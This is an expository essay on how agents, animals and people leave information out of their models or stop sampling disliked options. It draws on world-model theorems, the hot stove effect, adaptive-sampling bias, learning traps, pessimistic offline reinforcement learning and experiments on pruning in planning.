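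The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose that a robot slips 30 per cent of the time when it crosses an icy street. We offer it an either-or goal: cross the street 50 times and slip at most k times, or cross it 50 times and slip more than k times. Its first action commits it to one option. A perfect agent picks the first option if k is 15 or more and the second if k is 14 or less. Trying every k shows that it switches at 15, and 15/50 gives the 30 per cent chance of slipping. The switching point is less clear for an imperfect agent.

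Short-sighted agents are the exception because they need to know so little. If all of an agent's goals concern the next step, it only has to pick the action most likely to work. If it chooses the high street over the icy one, that shows which is safer, but the choice is consistent with almost any chance of slipping.

The theorem is consistent with value equivalence because its goals can mention any state, including states that differ only in what is on television. The charger robot couldn't satisfy a goal such as seeing the ship at most 20 times in 50 as reliably as the theorem requires, because it has no estimate of how often the ship appears. The more goals an agent masters, the less it can safely leave out, much as Grimm and colleagues' set of equivalent models shrinks to the true one. But neither result covers features that the description of the states omits.

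In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to worlds that they only partly observe, provided that the failure rate is below one half. It follows that an optimal agent must encode the world's transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states and have no deadline, so the agent can achieve them by wandering at random, without ever knowing that it has done so. It needs the transition probabilities only to make an initial choice between two options. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking time, and that the agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world if the goals concerned only what it observes.

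Real agents are competent in some areas and hopeless in others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent of a standard kind can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 100 per cent on all goals, however long. There will always be some long goal at which it does worse. They therefore ask what an agent must know about a single transition, given that it does well on goals that depend only on that transition. If P is the true probability of the transition, P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, n the maximum number of sub-goals and δ the failure rate, which must be below one half, then

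|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

If a transition happens half the time and goals have up to 50 sub-goals, a flawless agent's model must estimate the transition's probability to within 0.01. For an agent with a 10 per cent failure rate, the estimate must be within about 0.04. Where the agent isn't competent, its model can be completely wrong. One example is an agent that carries out tasks on websites, where success often depends on a few steps such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. But the certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of a world we already understand.

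In practice, an agent that fails at some goals may still need a good model of its world. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Yet the world models recovered from the agents' choices had low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

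### Does fitness beat truth?

Psychologists and philosophers have been debating a similar question about perception. Natural selection rewards an accurate picture of the world only so far as it helps an organism survive and reproduce. Donald Hoffman, Manish Singh, Chetan Prakash and their colleagues conclude that selection favours perception tuned to fitness over perception tuned to truth. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) describe the opposing view that natural selection shaped perception to show us structures that really exist in the world.

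For example, imagine a creature that comes across water in amounts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, equally often. Too little leaves it thirsty and too much drowns it, so amounts 2 and 3 are worth 10 to it and the others are worth nothing. Its eyes can distinguish only two colours. If one colour stands for 1 and 2 and the other for 3 and 4, colour tracks the amount, but water of either colour is worth 5 on average. If one colour stands for 2 and 3 and the other for 1 and 4, the creature always knows which water to approach, though it can't tell too little water from too much.

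The "fitness beats truth" theorem generalises this example. It puts the probability that the strategy tuned to fitness beats the one tuned to truth at no less than

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of different perceptual states that the creature can have. The bound is 78 per cent for ten perceptual states and 98 per cent for a hundred. (It says nothing about the single-celled Euglena, which *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* credits with only two.) But the theorem takes in every possible way of assigning fitness to states of the world, however erratic. In nature, similar amounts of water usually have similar effects, so the theorem's probability may be a poor guide to how often fitness and truth come apart for real animals.

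Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues object in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) that the earlier models gave each creature a single utility function. Real perceptual systems serve many goals and don't change whenever the goal does. In their evolutionary simulations, these two conditions together favour perception that represents the world as it is.

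Suppose the creature in the water example also needs deep water to hide in, so that amounts 3 and 4 are worth 10 for hiding and the others are worth nothing. The colours tuned to drinking are useless for hiding, because each covers one good amount and one bad one. To serve both goals, the creature needs four colours, one for each amount. This is the television problem again, and the evolutionary counterpart of the result about general agents. But the four colours would serve both goals equally well in any order. The example therefore favours perception that makes the right distinctions, but it doesn't show that perception resembles the world.

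Hoffman's side can accept that perception carries useful information. In *Objects of consciousness*, a lion is a symbol that our species uses, comparable to a blue icon on a computer desktop. The icon doesn't mean there is a blue rectangle inside the computer, but something in the world still triggers the lion symbol. The article also prints a critic's objection that truth serves fitness perfectly well when a tiger is charging at you. The two sides disagree about whether the tiger we see resembles anything in objective reality, but neither thinks evolution would produce an animal that fails to register tigers because they are dangerous.

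### Gorillas in the scan

People also drop information from moment to moment, depending on their current task. When people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere, psychologists call it inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews a study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) in which radiologists scrolled through five sets of CT images in search of lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last set. Most of the radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that many of those who missed it had looked straight at it. The image had reached their eyes and was lost afterwards, so selective sampling doesn't explain why they missed it.

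In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in one of the prints in a fingerprint-matching task. The gorilla was largely irrelevant to the task. Professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla. Robson and Tangen read this as a sign of expertise, since experts have learned to filter out information that doesn't help them match prints.

This defence works as long as the unexpected object doesn't matter. Other radiology experiments have used objects that do, such as a large breast mass in images that participants were checking for something else. A radiologist who misses the mass may have done what the task required, but the scan was done for the patient's health, and the search for nodules was only part of that.

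People sometimes miss even things that matter to their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which Pammer and colleagues showed people photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and asked whether it was safe to drive. Ten per cent didn't report a child running towards the road, and over half didn't report an adult or child standing close by. With so little time, some of these failures may reflect the limits of human vision more than the effects of a goal. All of these experiments also rely on what people report afterwards, so some participants may have seen the object and forgotten it.

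### When an omission becomes an error

In all of these cases, the system keeps information that is relevant to its goal, whether or not that information is favourable. The delivery robot lost the ice from its images because it trained in summer. Slipping on ice during training would have pushed it to keep the ice. Selective representation therefore gives little support to the idea that agents filter out information because it is unfavourable.

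Leaving something out becomes an error when the agent treats two states as the same even though they require different actions. This can happen because its goal changes (as with the robot and the ship), because its task was narrower than its purpose (as with the radiologist and the mass), or because the world changes while its goal stays the same.

Suppose again that the kitchen door locks whenever the ship is on screen. The robot learned its way around in the evenings, when the ship was on only 10 per cent of the time, and it discarded the picture because it so rarely mattered. Its model gives the door a 90 per cent chance of opening, which is accurate for evenings. Its owner then moves the robot to the morning shift, when the ship is on 80 per cent of the time and the door opens only 20 per cent of the time. The robot now holds a false belief about the door, although it never updated in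 a biased way and did not want to believe the door was open. If it keeps trying the door, it will at least learn the new average. If it gives up on the kitchen after a few failures, it may never find out that the door opens whenever the horse is showing.

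## Why do learners stay wrong about what they avoid?

A robot that gives up on the kitchen after a few locked doors never gathers the evidence that would prove it wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) uses restaurants as an everyday example. People go back to the ones they liked, so they soon find out if a good first meal was a fluke, but they don't go back after a bad first meal, so they don't find out if that was a fluke.

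### Giving up on a good option

Suppose an option yields +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, so each try yields 0.2 on average. A learner adds up its results from zero and never tries the option again once the total falls below zero.

Let h be the probability that the learner ever leaves. It leaves immediately if the first try loses, which has probability 0.4. If the first try wins, the total stands at 1, and the learner leaves only if the total later drops by 1 and then by 1 again. Each of these drops has probability h, because the total always moves by the same rules. So

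h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. The total drifts upwards, so some learners never leave, which rules out 1. Two thirds of learners therefore abandon an option worth having.

Learners that leave also underestimate the option. They leave when their total payoff is −1, so their average is −1 if they leave after one try and −1/3 if they leave after three. For the learners that stay, the average settles at the correct 0.2. If the option won only 40 per cent of the time, every learner would eventually leave, after five tries on average. Learners that are too optimistic about the bad option therefore all correct their mistake through experience, but only a third of learners ever get the good option right.

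Someone who saw two thirds of the learners refuse a favourable gamble might conclude that they disliked risk. Denrell and March propose that much of the apparent aversion to risk and novelty in people and organisations arises because learners who avoid an option don't find out that they were wrong about it.

The learner records every payoff correctly and gives wins and losses equal weight (whether people learn at different rates from good and bad news is a separate question). Its goal affects only whether it tries the option again, so this is selective sampling without biased updating.

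### Trying less often

Giving up an option for good is an extreme reaction. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains when a learner samples a disliked option less often but doesn't give it up.

In his model, the learner first observes k payoffs, with average x̄₁. It then observes n more, where n is at least 1 and increases with x̄₁. All the payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, with true mean u. Since the new payoffs average u, the learner's expected final average, given x̄₁, is

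u + (x̄₁ − u) × k / (k + n)

The term x̄₁ − u is the luck in the first sample, and k/(k + n) is the share of it that remains in the final average. A lucky start leads to a large second sample, which dilutes the luck more than the small sample that follows an unlucky start. Good and bad luck cancel out on average in the first sample, but more of the bad luck remains, so the expected final average is below u.

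For example, suppose the true mean payoff is 0 and the learner starts with two payoffs. It takes ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. If payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end with a negative average.

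The proof holds for any distribution with a finite mean, and Denrell extends it to learners that give more weight to recent payoffs. The bias shrinks as samples grow, and it reverses if the learner samples more after a poor start. For example, a chemist who runs extra trials whenever the first results disappoint, and averages all the results, will tend to overestimate the yield. The direction of her error depends on when she collects more data, regardless of what she hopes to find.

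### Calibrated and mostly pessimistic

A plain average doesn't account for small samples being less reliable. Bayes's rule does, which removes the bias in one sense but not in another.

Suppose a Bayesian learner knows that half of all options win 60 per cent of the time and the other half win 40 per cent. Each win multiplies the odds that its option is good by 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5, so the odds fall below 1 when the running total falls below zero. If the learner cared only about its next payoff, it would leave at the same point as the learner in the first example, and it would then be 40 per cent confident that its option was good.

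Imagine 600 such learners, half of them with good options:

| | Leave, 40% confident | Stay, almost certain |
|---|---|---|
| Good option | 200 | 100 |
| Bad option | 300 | 0 |

The learners are perfectly calibrated. Of the 500 that leave, 200 had a good option, which matches their 40 per cent confidence. Counting the 100 that stay, average confidence is 50 per cent. Yet five out of six learners think their option is probably bad, when only half of the options are. Calibration doesn't require equal numbers of optimists and pessimists, and the average here balances because the few optimists are much surer of their view than the many pessimists are.

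Denrell proves a general version of this result for normally distributed payoffs and option values. If learners take larger samples when their first impression is better, their average belief equals the average value of all the options, but more than half of them end up with a belief below that average. In his simulation, learners sampled an option twice, then took ten more samples if their first impression was better and one if it was worse. When the payoffs varied as much as the options' true values, 53.4 per cent of learners ended up with a belief below the average.

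He says most learners underestimate their options, but he compares their estimates with the value of the average option rather than the value of each learner's own. Of the 600 learners, only the 200 that abandoned good options underrate what they had. The 300 with bad options are slightly too optimistic, because they expect to lose 0.04 per try when they would lose 0.2.

None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which concerns evidence that can be gathered without any loss. These learners can get evidence only by taking the gamble, so a learner that expects to lose must accept that expected loss to get it.

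### The attentional trap

Outcomes in these examples involve luck, but a learner can fall into a similar trap even if each option always has the same outcome. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes a trap that combines avoidance with selective representation. For example, a beekeeper can collect honey from any bee except those with both two legs and single wings, which sting. After a sting or two, the beekeeper may decide that only legs matter and stop looking at wings. All two-legged bees now look alike, so the beekeeper avoids them all, including the friendly ones with double wings. Avoiding them prevents the beekeeper from discovering that wings matter too.

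Rich and Gureckis first simulated this with ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories. ALCOVE shifts its attention towards the features that have helped it predict outcomes. It lost 5 points for approaching a prospect that had both of two critical features and earned 1 point for approaching any other. When the model learned the outcome of every prospect, including those it avoided, it soon reached the maximum score of 12 points per block of 16 trials. When it learned only the outcomes of the prospects it approached, it kept avoiding some good ones.

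Two further simulations isolate the cause of the trap. With attention learning switched off, the model took longer to avoid the bad prospects but reached a near-perfect score, even though it learned only from what it approached. With attention learning on, it avoided the trap if it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen trials instead. The trap therefore requires both narrowed attention and a lack of feedback on the prospects the model avoids.

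In the experiment, 101 people saw cartoon bees with four features, two of which mattered. Over 64 trials, approaching a friendly bee added 2 cents to a participant's bonus, approaching a dangerous one took away 10 cents, and avoiding a bee changed nothing. In one condition, participants got no feedback on the bees they avoided, like the beekeeper. In the other, they also found out what each avoided bee would have done.

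In a later test without feedback, participants who had learned about every bee chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, against 71.5 per cent for those who had learned only from the bees they approached. The second group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely. They estimated that 35.8 per cent of hives were dangerous, while the full-feedback group estimated 28.2 per cent and the true figure was 25, but the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Their scores did not differ significantly either, partly because a few people with full feedback approached almost everything. The people without full feedback approached more bees than the other group in the first 16 trials, so a lack of curiosity doesn't explain the trap.

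Full feedback was the only remedy that Rich and Gureckis tested on people in that paper. They tested two others in simulations, giving each prospect its own distinctive features and hiding a random feature on a quarter of trials. Both helped after 20 blocks of learning, but after four blocks, distinctive features helped only slightly and hiding features did harm. In *The limits of learning* (2018), they report that people robustly fell into the trap despite several interventions that should have reduced it. Children may be less vulnerable. Liquin and Gopnik found that children explored more and learned more than adults in a task with such a trap (*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*).

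The trap gets worse when the environment changes. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, changed which bees were dangerous partway through a similar task. Of the participants who learned only from bees they approached, 21 had settled on a rule that made them avoid all the bees whose status then changed. None of these 21 noticed the change, and 19 still followed their old rule at the end. Among those who had learned the correct two-feature rule, 69 per cent noticed. In a second experiment, telling people to expect a change did not eliminate the change blindness.

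But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because only 40 per cent of Rich and Gureckis's participants identified the right two features even with full feedback. In slides about this research from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), a discussant also notes that people hold wrong beliefs even when information is freely available. Researchers also disagree about the evidence for the original effect. Denrell considers the experimental support good, but Rich and Gureckis wrote in 2015 that the version with a single uncertain option had been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

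### Averages that run low

Many algorithms choose what to try next based on their results so far, and so do clinical trials that move patients towards the more promising treatment. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the average result for every option in such data is too low in expectation, if the method of choosing meets two conditions:

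- *Exploit*: if the method would pick an option with a low average, it would also pick that option with a higher average, other things being equal.
- *Independence of irrelevant options*: as long as the method doesn't pick an option, that option's results have no effect on which of the others it picks.

Suppose two treatments each work half the time. A trial gives each to one patient, then gives a third patient whichever did better, with ties going to the first treatment. If the first treatment succeeds, it always gets another patient, and its expected observed success rate is 0.75. If it fails, it gets another patient only when the second treatment has also failed, so its expected observed rate is 0.125. Overall, its expected observed rate is 0.4375, below the true rate of 0.5. The second treatment's is also 0.4375.

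This is compatible with the winner's curse, the tendency to overrate whichever option looks best. The treatment that comes out on top in a given trial has probably been lucky, even though the estimate for any particular treatment, averaged over many repeated trials, is too low.

Someone who knows about the bias can correct it. One method takes a second sample at every step and uses only the second samples to estimate the averages. This removes the bias but wastes half the data. Nie and colleagues instead add some randomness to the algorithm's choices, then allow for how it chose when estimating the averages. In experiments with 8 to 40 samples, their method left between 2 and 18 per cent of the original bias, and it usually reduced the overall error too. But it requires knowing exactly how the algorithm made its choices, so it won't work on every existing dataset.

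### Pessimism by design

Some machine learners give unfamiliar states a low value on purpose. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new while it learns, so its overestimates go uncorrected as well as its underestimates. Worse, a planner looks for whatever its world model rates most highly, and the high rating is often due to a mistake in the model.

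Suppose the delivery robot has records of one main road, which it correctly values at 5. Its model estimates the value of ten alleys it has no records of. Each alley is really worth 3, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. The chance that at least one alley appears to be worth 6 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. The robot will therefore almost always choose an alley and get 3 instead of 5, even though its estimates are right on average.

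In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) deal with this by making the model pessimistic. They train four models on the same data, and where the models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the algorithm treats that combination of state and action as unknown. Any simulated run that reaches an unknown combination moves to a dead end, where it receives a large penalty forever. This cuts off imagined futures because they are unfamiliar, while other planners cut them off because they look bad. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy can't score much better in the pessimistic model than in reality, provided the model is accurate for every combination the algorithm treats as known.

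In simulated walking and running tasks, planning without this safeguard worked well at first, but performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement as the planner exploited the model's errors. With the safeguard, learning was much steadier. MOReL matched or beat the best earlier results on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes other methods that subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead of ending the run. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ends the run, with a reward of zero from then on.

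Pessimism also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar states that are actually good. If one of the alleys were worth 8, the pessimistic robot would still take the main road. MOReL's guaranteed performance is worse the sooner the best policy enters unfamiliar states. On a simulated one-legged hopper, it scored 3,642 when the data came from a partly trained policy and 2,354 when they came from random movements. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, no offline method can avoid a loss of this kind, because the data don't include what the best policy would find.

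MOReL gives an alley a low value so that the agent acts safely. Its designers don't claim that the alley is bad, and they know that the algorithm will sometimes treat a state as unknown even though its model of that state is accurate. Anyone who reads these values as estimates of how good the alleys are will make the same mistake as the learner that walked away from a good option.

### The price of trying again

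Agents that can keep experimenting can remedy such errors by trying options that currently look worse. The simplest way is to be more patient. If the learner in the first example left only when its total reached −5, instead of −1, it would abandon the good option with probability (2/3)⁵, or 13 per cent, instead of 67. But it would also lose 5 on every bad option before leaving, instead of 1. Denrell and March identify the same trade-off in slower or less precise adaptation, which protects good options from hasty rejection but also makes people persist with bad ones.

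An exploration bonus targets this effort better. An upper confidence bound algorithm adds a bonus to each option's average, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less, and picks the option with the highest total. It can therefore retry a neglected option despite a poor average. Nie and colleagues compared such an algorithm with a greedy one, which always picks the highest average. With the bonus, the bias in the best option's average quickly approached zero, whereas the greedy algorithm sometimes kept choosing a worse option and its bias persisted. The bonus did not remove the bias for the worse options, because the algorithm still tried them less after unluckily low results.

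An agent can also pick an option at random on, say, one try in ten. Nie and colleagues found that this eventually removed almost all the bias for every option. With two options, though, the agent would pick the worse one on 5 per cent of its tries for as long as it kept exploring.

Some experiments are also too dangerous to repeat. A robot that keeps testing an icy street may break before it learns anything useful. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* simulated agents that kept a separate fear signal instead of merging punishments and rewards into one total. The separate signal made their learning safe but still efficient. How much fear influenced their choices varied with their uncertainty.

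A bonus also works only if the agent can tell what it hasn't tried. The beekeeper who ignores wings puts all two-legged bees in one category, though only half are friendly. A bonus would occasionally send the beekeeper back to them, losing 4 cents on average with the experiment's payoffs. That average is correct for two-legged bees as a group, so the beekeeper would go back to avoiding them. To learn which ones are friendly, the beekeeper would have to wonder why some give honey, and look at their wings.

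## Do planners stop thinking about outcomes they dislike?

The beekeeper who ignores wings is missing data, but a planner with all the data it needs can also go wrong if it doesn't think its options through to the end.

No planner can think through everything. Each player in a chess game usually has about 30 moves to choose from. Looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means considering about 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means over 650 billion. Planning a route or cooking a meal raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Practical planners therefore prune the tree of possible futures, dropping some branches without examining them. Whether pruning does any harm depends on how they choose which branches to drop.

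### Safe and unsafe pruning

Chess programs have long used a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose you have worked out that moving your rook leaves you a pawn ahead, even after the opponent's best reply. You then consider moving your bishop, and in the first reply you examine, you lose a knight. You can reject the bishop move without looking at the other replies. The opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for you, so the outcome will be at least as bad as losing the knight.

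Alpha-beta pruning never changes the value of the best move found. If it happens to examine moves in the best order, it reduces the 810,000 sequences to 1,799, though looking two moves further still multiplies the work by about thirty. A planner with no opponent can also prune safely. If it has found a route worth 50, it can ignore one that starts by losing 100 and has a single move left, provided no move gains more than 140.

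A cruder rule is to stop thinking about a line of play as soon as something bad happens in it. This takes little computation because it requires no comparison with the alternatives, but it can change which move the planner chooses. A chess player who stops at the loss of the queen will never find a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate.

### Six boxes and a large loss

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people use the cruder rule. The 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move had a fixed result: a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a large loss. The large loss was 70 pence for 15 volunteers, 100 for 16 and 140 for the other 15.

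The volunteers first practised until they could reliably find their way from one box to another. They then played 24 rounds to learn the payoffs, and 24 more that the researchers analysed. Each round started in a random box and lasted two to eight moves, which gave up to 256 possible sequences. Half the time, they had to enter their last two to four moves together, without seeing any results in between, which forced them to plan.

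In one three-move problem, people could take a large loss, lose another 20 and then win 140. They could instead take a route with only small gains and losses, which lost 20 overall.

| Large loss | Total through the loss | Total around it | Price of going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | +20 | −20 | 40 |
| 70 | +50 | −20 | 70 |

When the loss was 140, people reliably avoided it, which didn't reduce their total. When the loss was much smaller, they were willing to take it. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

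This behaviour alone doesn't prove that people stopped thinking when they reached the loss. They might have struggled to look so far ahead, whatever was there. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted a series of models to the choices. The central one values a move as

value = result of this move + (1 − γ) × value of the best next move

where γ is the probability that the person stops thinking at this point. The model has one γ for large losses and another for all other results. For example, losing 100 and then winning 140 gives a total of 40. Someone who stops 20 per cent of the time after a large loss would value this sequence at −100 + 0.8 × 140 = 12 and accept it. Someone who stops half the time would value it at −30 and refuse.

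A model in which people always looked ahead to the end predicted 77 per cent of choices. The fit improved when the model allowed people to stop looking ahead early, and improved again when large losses had their own stopping rate, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. The best model, which also included an attraction to boxes that had usually paid off, predicted 91 per cent of choices. About 40 per cent of the time, people used their last move to enter the box that led to the 140-pence gain, losing 20 pence when they could have won 20.

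In the best model, 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop thinking ahead after a large loss than after other results. The stopping rate did not differ reliably between the three groups, so people pruned just as much when it was costing them money. The group with the 70-pence loss gave up the most income. Huys and colleagues call this pruning Pavlovian, meaning it is a reflex that persists whatever its results. They compare it to pigeons that keep pecking a light that signals food, even when every peck cancels the food.

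### Hating the loss or ignoring what follows

People generally dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, and this loss aversion could produce choices similar to those of someone who stops thinking ahead at a large loss. Someone who always stops there values a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 at −100. Someone who considers both results, but feels the loss as if it were 240, also arrives at −100. If the gain rose to 300, the loss-averse person would accept the sequence, but the person who stops at the loss would still refuse it, having never considered the gain.

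To separate these explanations, Huys and colleagues fitted further models that gave each of the four results its own weight. People did treat the largest loss as about 1.4 times as important as an equal gain. But a separate stopping rate for large losses still improved the fit, while adding the weights to the best model did not improve it.

In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 30 depressed people who were not taking medication and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned heavily after large losses. This time the best model included both pruning and separate weights, so loss aversion may matter more than the earlier results suggested, but loss aversion alone still doesn't explain the pruning.

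The evidence linking pruning to mood is less consistent. In a 2012 study, volunteers with more symptoms of depression pruned more after large losses, although all of them were healthy and their symptoms were mild. Pruning was not significantly related to neuroticism, an established risk factor for depression. According to the theory behind the research, people at risk of depression prune too much, but during a depressive episode they prune too little and so dwell on bad outcomes. Faulkner and colleagues therefore expected their depressed participants to prune less, but they found no difference between the groups and no relationship between pruning and levels of depression or anxiety.

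People with methamphetamine use disorder did prune more after losses than healthy people, according to *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*. The paper suggests that someone who stops thinking ahead at the pain of withdrawal may never consider the benefits of abstinence. The difference in pruning still needs to be replicated.

Lally, Huys and colleagues (2017), in *The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning*, looked for brain activity linked to pruning. Jonathan Roiser, a member of the team, summarised the imaging results in a talk abstract published by the University of Oxford. Every participant planned worse when the best sequence included a large loss. Avoiding such sequences was correlated with activity in the amygdala and the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with Pavlovian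 conditioning and depression. The team also estimated how much pruning had influenced each choice, and this estimate also correlated with activity in the cingulate area. These correlations don't establish that either area causes pruning.

### How much does pruning cost?

A follow-up study, *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015), examined how pruning combines with other shortcuts. *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv) discusses one of the study's five-move problems. The best route lost 70, won 140, lost 70 twice and won 140 again, for a total of 70. People most often chose a route worth 60.

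Pruning helps to explain this choice, because the best route begins with a large loss. But people also split long problems into shorter pieces that ended with the 140-point gain, and they reused pieces they remembered. Both habits also favoured the route they chose. The way they split the problems was close to the best available compromise between earnings and mental effort, so it may have been reasonable to give up 10 points in order to think less.

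People also prune branches that are merely unlikely. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, participants planned a spaceship's journey between planets and tended to ignore improbable outcomes. The evidence that people avoid thinking about outcomes they dislike is therefore the extra pruning that follows a large loss, rather than pruning in itself.

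Even this extra pruning is quite different from wishful thinking. The people in the box experiments had learned where each move led and how much it gained or lost, so they could prune without believing anything false about the boxes. Their error also made them too pessimistic, because they counted the loss and ignored the gain that followed.

A planner is too optimistic only if it leaves out the loss itself. Suppose a night out is worth +20 this evening and −70 tomorrow. Someone who ignores tomorrow because it is unpleasant to think about will value the night at +20, when it is worth −50. The planner in the Huys model would include the −70 whenever it thought that far ahead. So the experiments support the idea that people stop thinking ahead when they reach a bad outcome, but they don't explain why people reach conclusions that suit them.

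### Looking as an action

In Alexander's account, reward trains the brain circuits that decide whether to turn and look for a lion, but not the ones that recognise it. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* speculates that a task as new as filing taxes may use both kinds of circuit. If reward fully controlled what people believed about their taxes, they could convince themselves that they had paid, even if they received letters saying otherwise. If reward had only 5 per cent of the control, they might learn not to check whether they had paid.

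Several readers objected that reward would teach people to see lions, since being eaten is much worse than having your day spoiled. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander replied with the case of someone who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but won't sell until retirement. They feel rich when they see a green arrow and poor when they see a red one. They wouldn't be punished for misreading the arrow, yet they don't start to see red arrows as green.

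Alexander concedes that the visual system might be unable to learn this one mistake without damaging sight in general. That seems a serious alternative explanation, because the Bitcoin owner also needs to tell red from green at traffic lights. The example shows that perception resists wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that the brain protects perception from reward.

Another reader proposed that the part of the brain that directs visual attention has its own reward signal, which responds to anything scary or exciting, so spotting a lion is rewarded. Opening an email from the tax office would depend on a different signal, which tracks how well things are going in general. If this is right, looking at a lion is a poor model for opening that email.

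Alexander gives a better example from his own diet. He was visiting friends who sometimes leave brownies on the kitchen counter, and he wanted one but didn't want to be tempted. He found himself checking the edge of the counter while avoiding looking where brownies were most likely to be. His eyesight was working normally, but he was sampling selectively, within a fraction of a second.

### Coconuts and red teams

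Byrnes extends the argument from what agents look at to what they think about. He uses "valence" to mean a brain signal that keeps a thought when the signal is positive and discards the thought when the signal is negative. The valence of a complex thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts.

In Byrnes's example, someone wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. They hold the end of a plan in mind, "and then the coconut is open", and search for a beginning that could lead to it. The attractive ending makes the search attractive. If the ending has a valence of +3 and a tedious step has a valence of −1, the combined thought is still positive, so the person continues.

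Now suppose the same person has designed a widget and tries to think of reasons it might fail. They have to keep in mind the ending "and then the widget fails", which means embarrassment and a lot of extra work. If that ending has a valence of −3, an interesting idea worth +1 still leaves the total at −2, so the designer will avoid the exercise or give it up at the first excuse. Companies often assign this task to a red team, a separate group who want to find faults because that is their job.

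The designer could reach a one-sided conclusion without any biased updating. If they have thought of ten reasons why the widget will work and only one why it might fail, they can weigh all eleven fairly and still be overconfident. People also learn to predict where a line of thought will take them, so someone who dislikes doubting a belief may avoid a good argument against it from the start.

In the box experiments, people began to evaluate a route and stopped when they met a loss. Byrnes's designer may never start the search at all, because its purpose is unpleasant. The experiments make Byrnes's mechanism more plausible but don't test it.

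### Two planners in one head

John Wentworth's *Why Motivated Reasoning?* attributes motivated reasoning to a conflict between a short-range planner and a long-range one, as in its example of the late-night computer game. Wentworth also argues against the view that motivated reasoning evolved mainly to help people negotiate with others, citing people who make up a story about why they did nothing wrong even when an apology would obviously serve them better.

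In this account, the unwelcome thought comes up. The player knows that it is bedtime, and the short-range planner looks for an answer to that thought. This describes excuses well, but Byrnes's mechanism can produce them too, because "and then I can keep playing" is an attractive conclusion, and the player can look for a reason that leads to it.

One commenter objected that gamblers also overrate their next lottery ticket, which doesn't seem to bring any short-term benefit. Wentworth could reply that the belief itself is pleasant. But then the short-range planner is just searching for pleasant thoughts, and little separates his mechanism from Byrnes's. Another commenter thought that both could be right, with a short-range planner putting pressure on a long-range one in a way that evolution would find costly to remove. (A third argued that any system that controls something has to expect to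 succeed, which would put the bias in its predictions instead of its search.)

### The parent at the window

People can worry for hours, which they shouldn't be able to do if they drop unpleasant thoughts. Byrnes describes a parent whose child hasn't come home by curfew. The parent stares out of the window and imagines that the child has been injured, then arrested, then murdered. Byrnes accepts that this is a counterexample to his claim that the appeal of the outcome drives the search.

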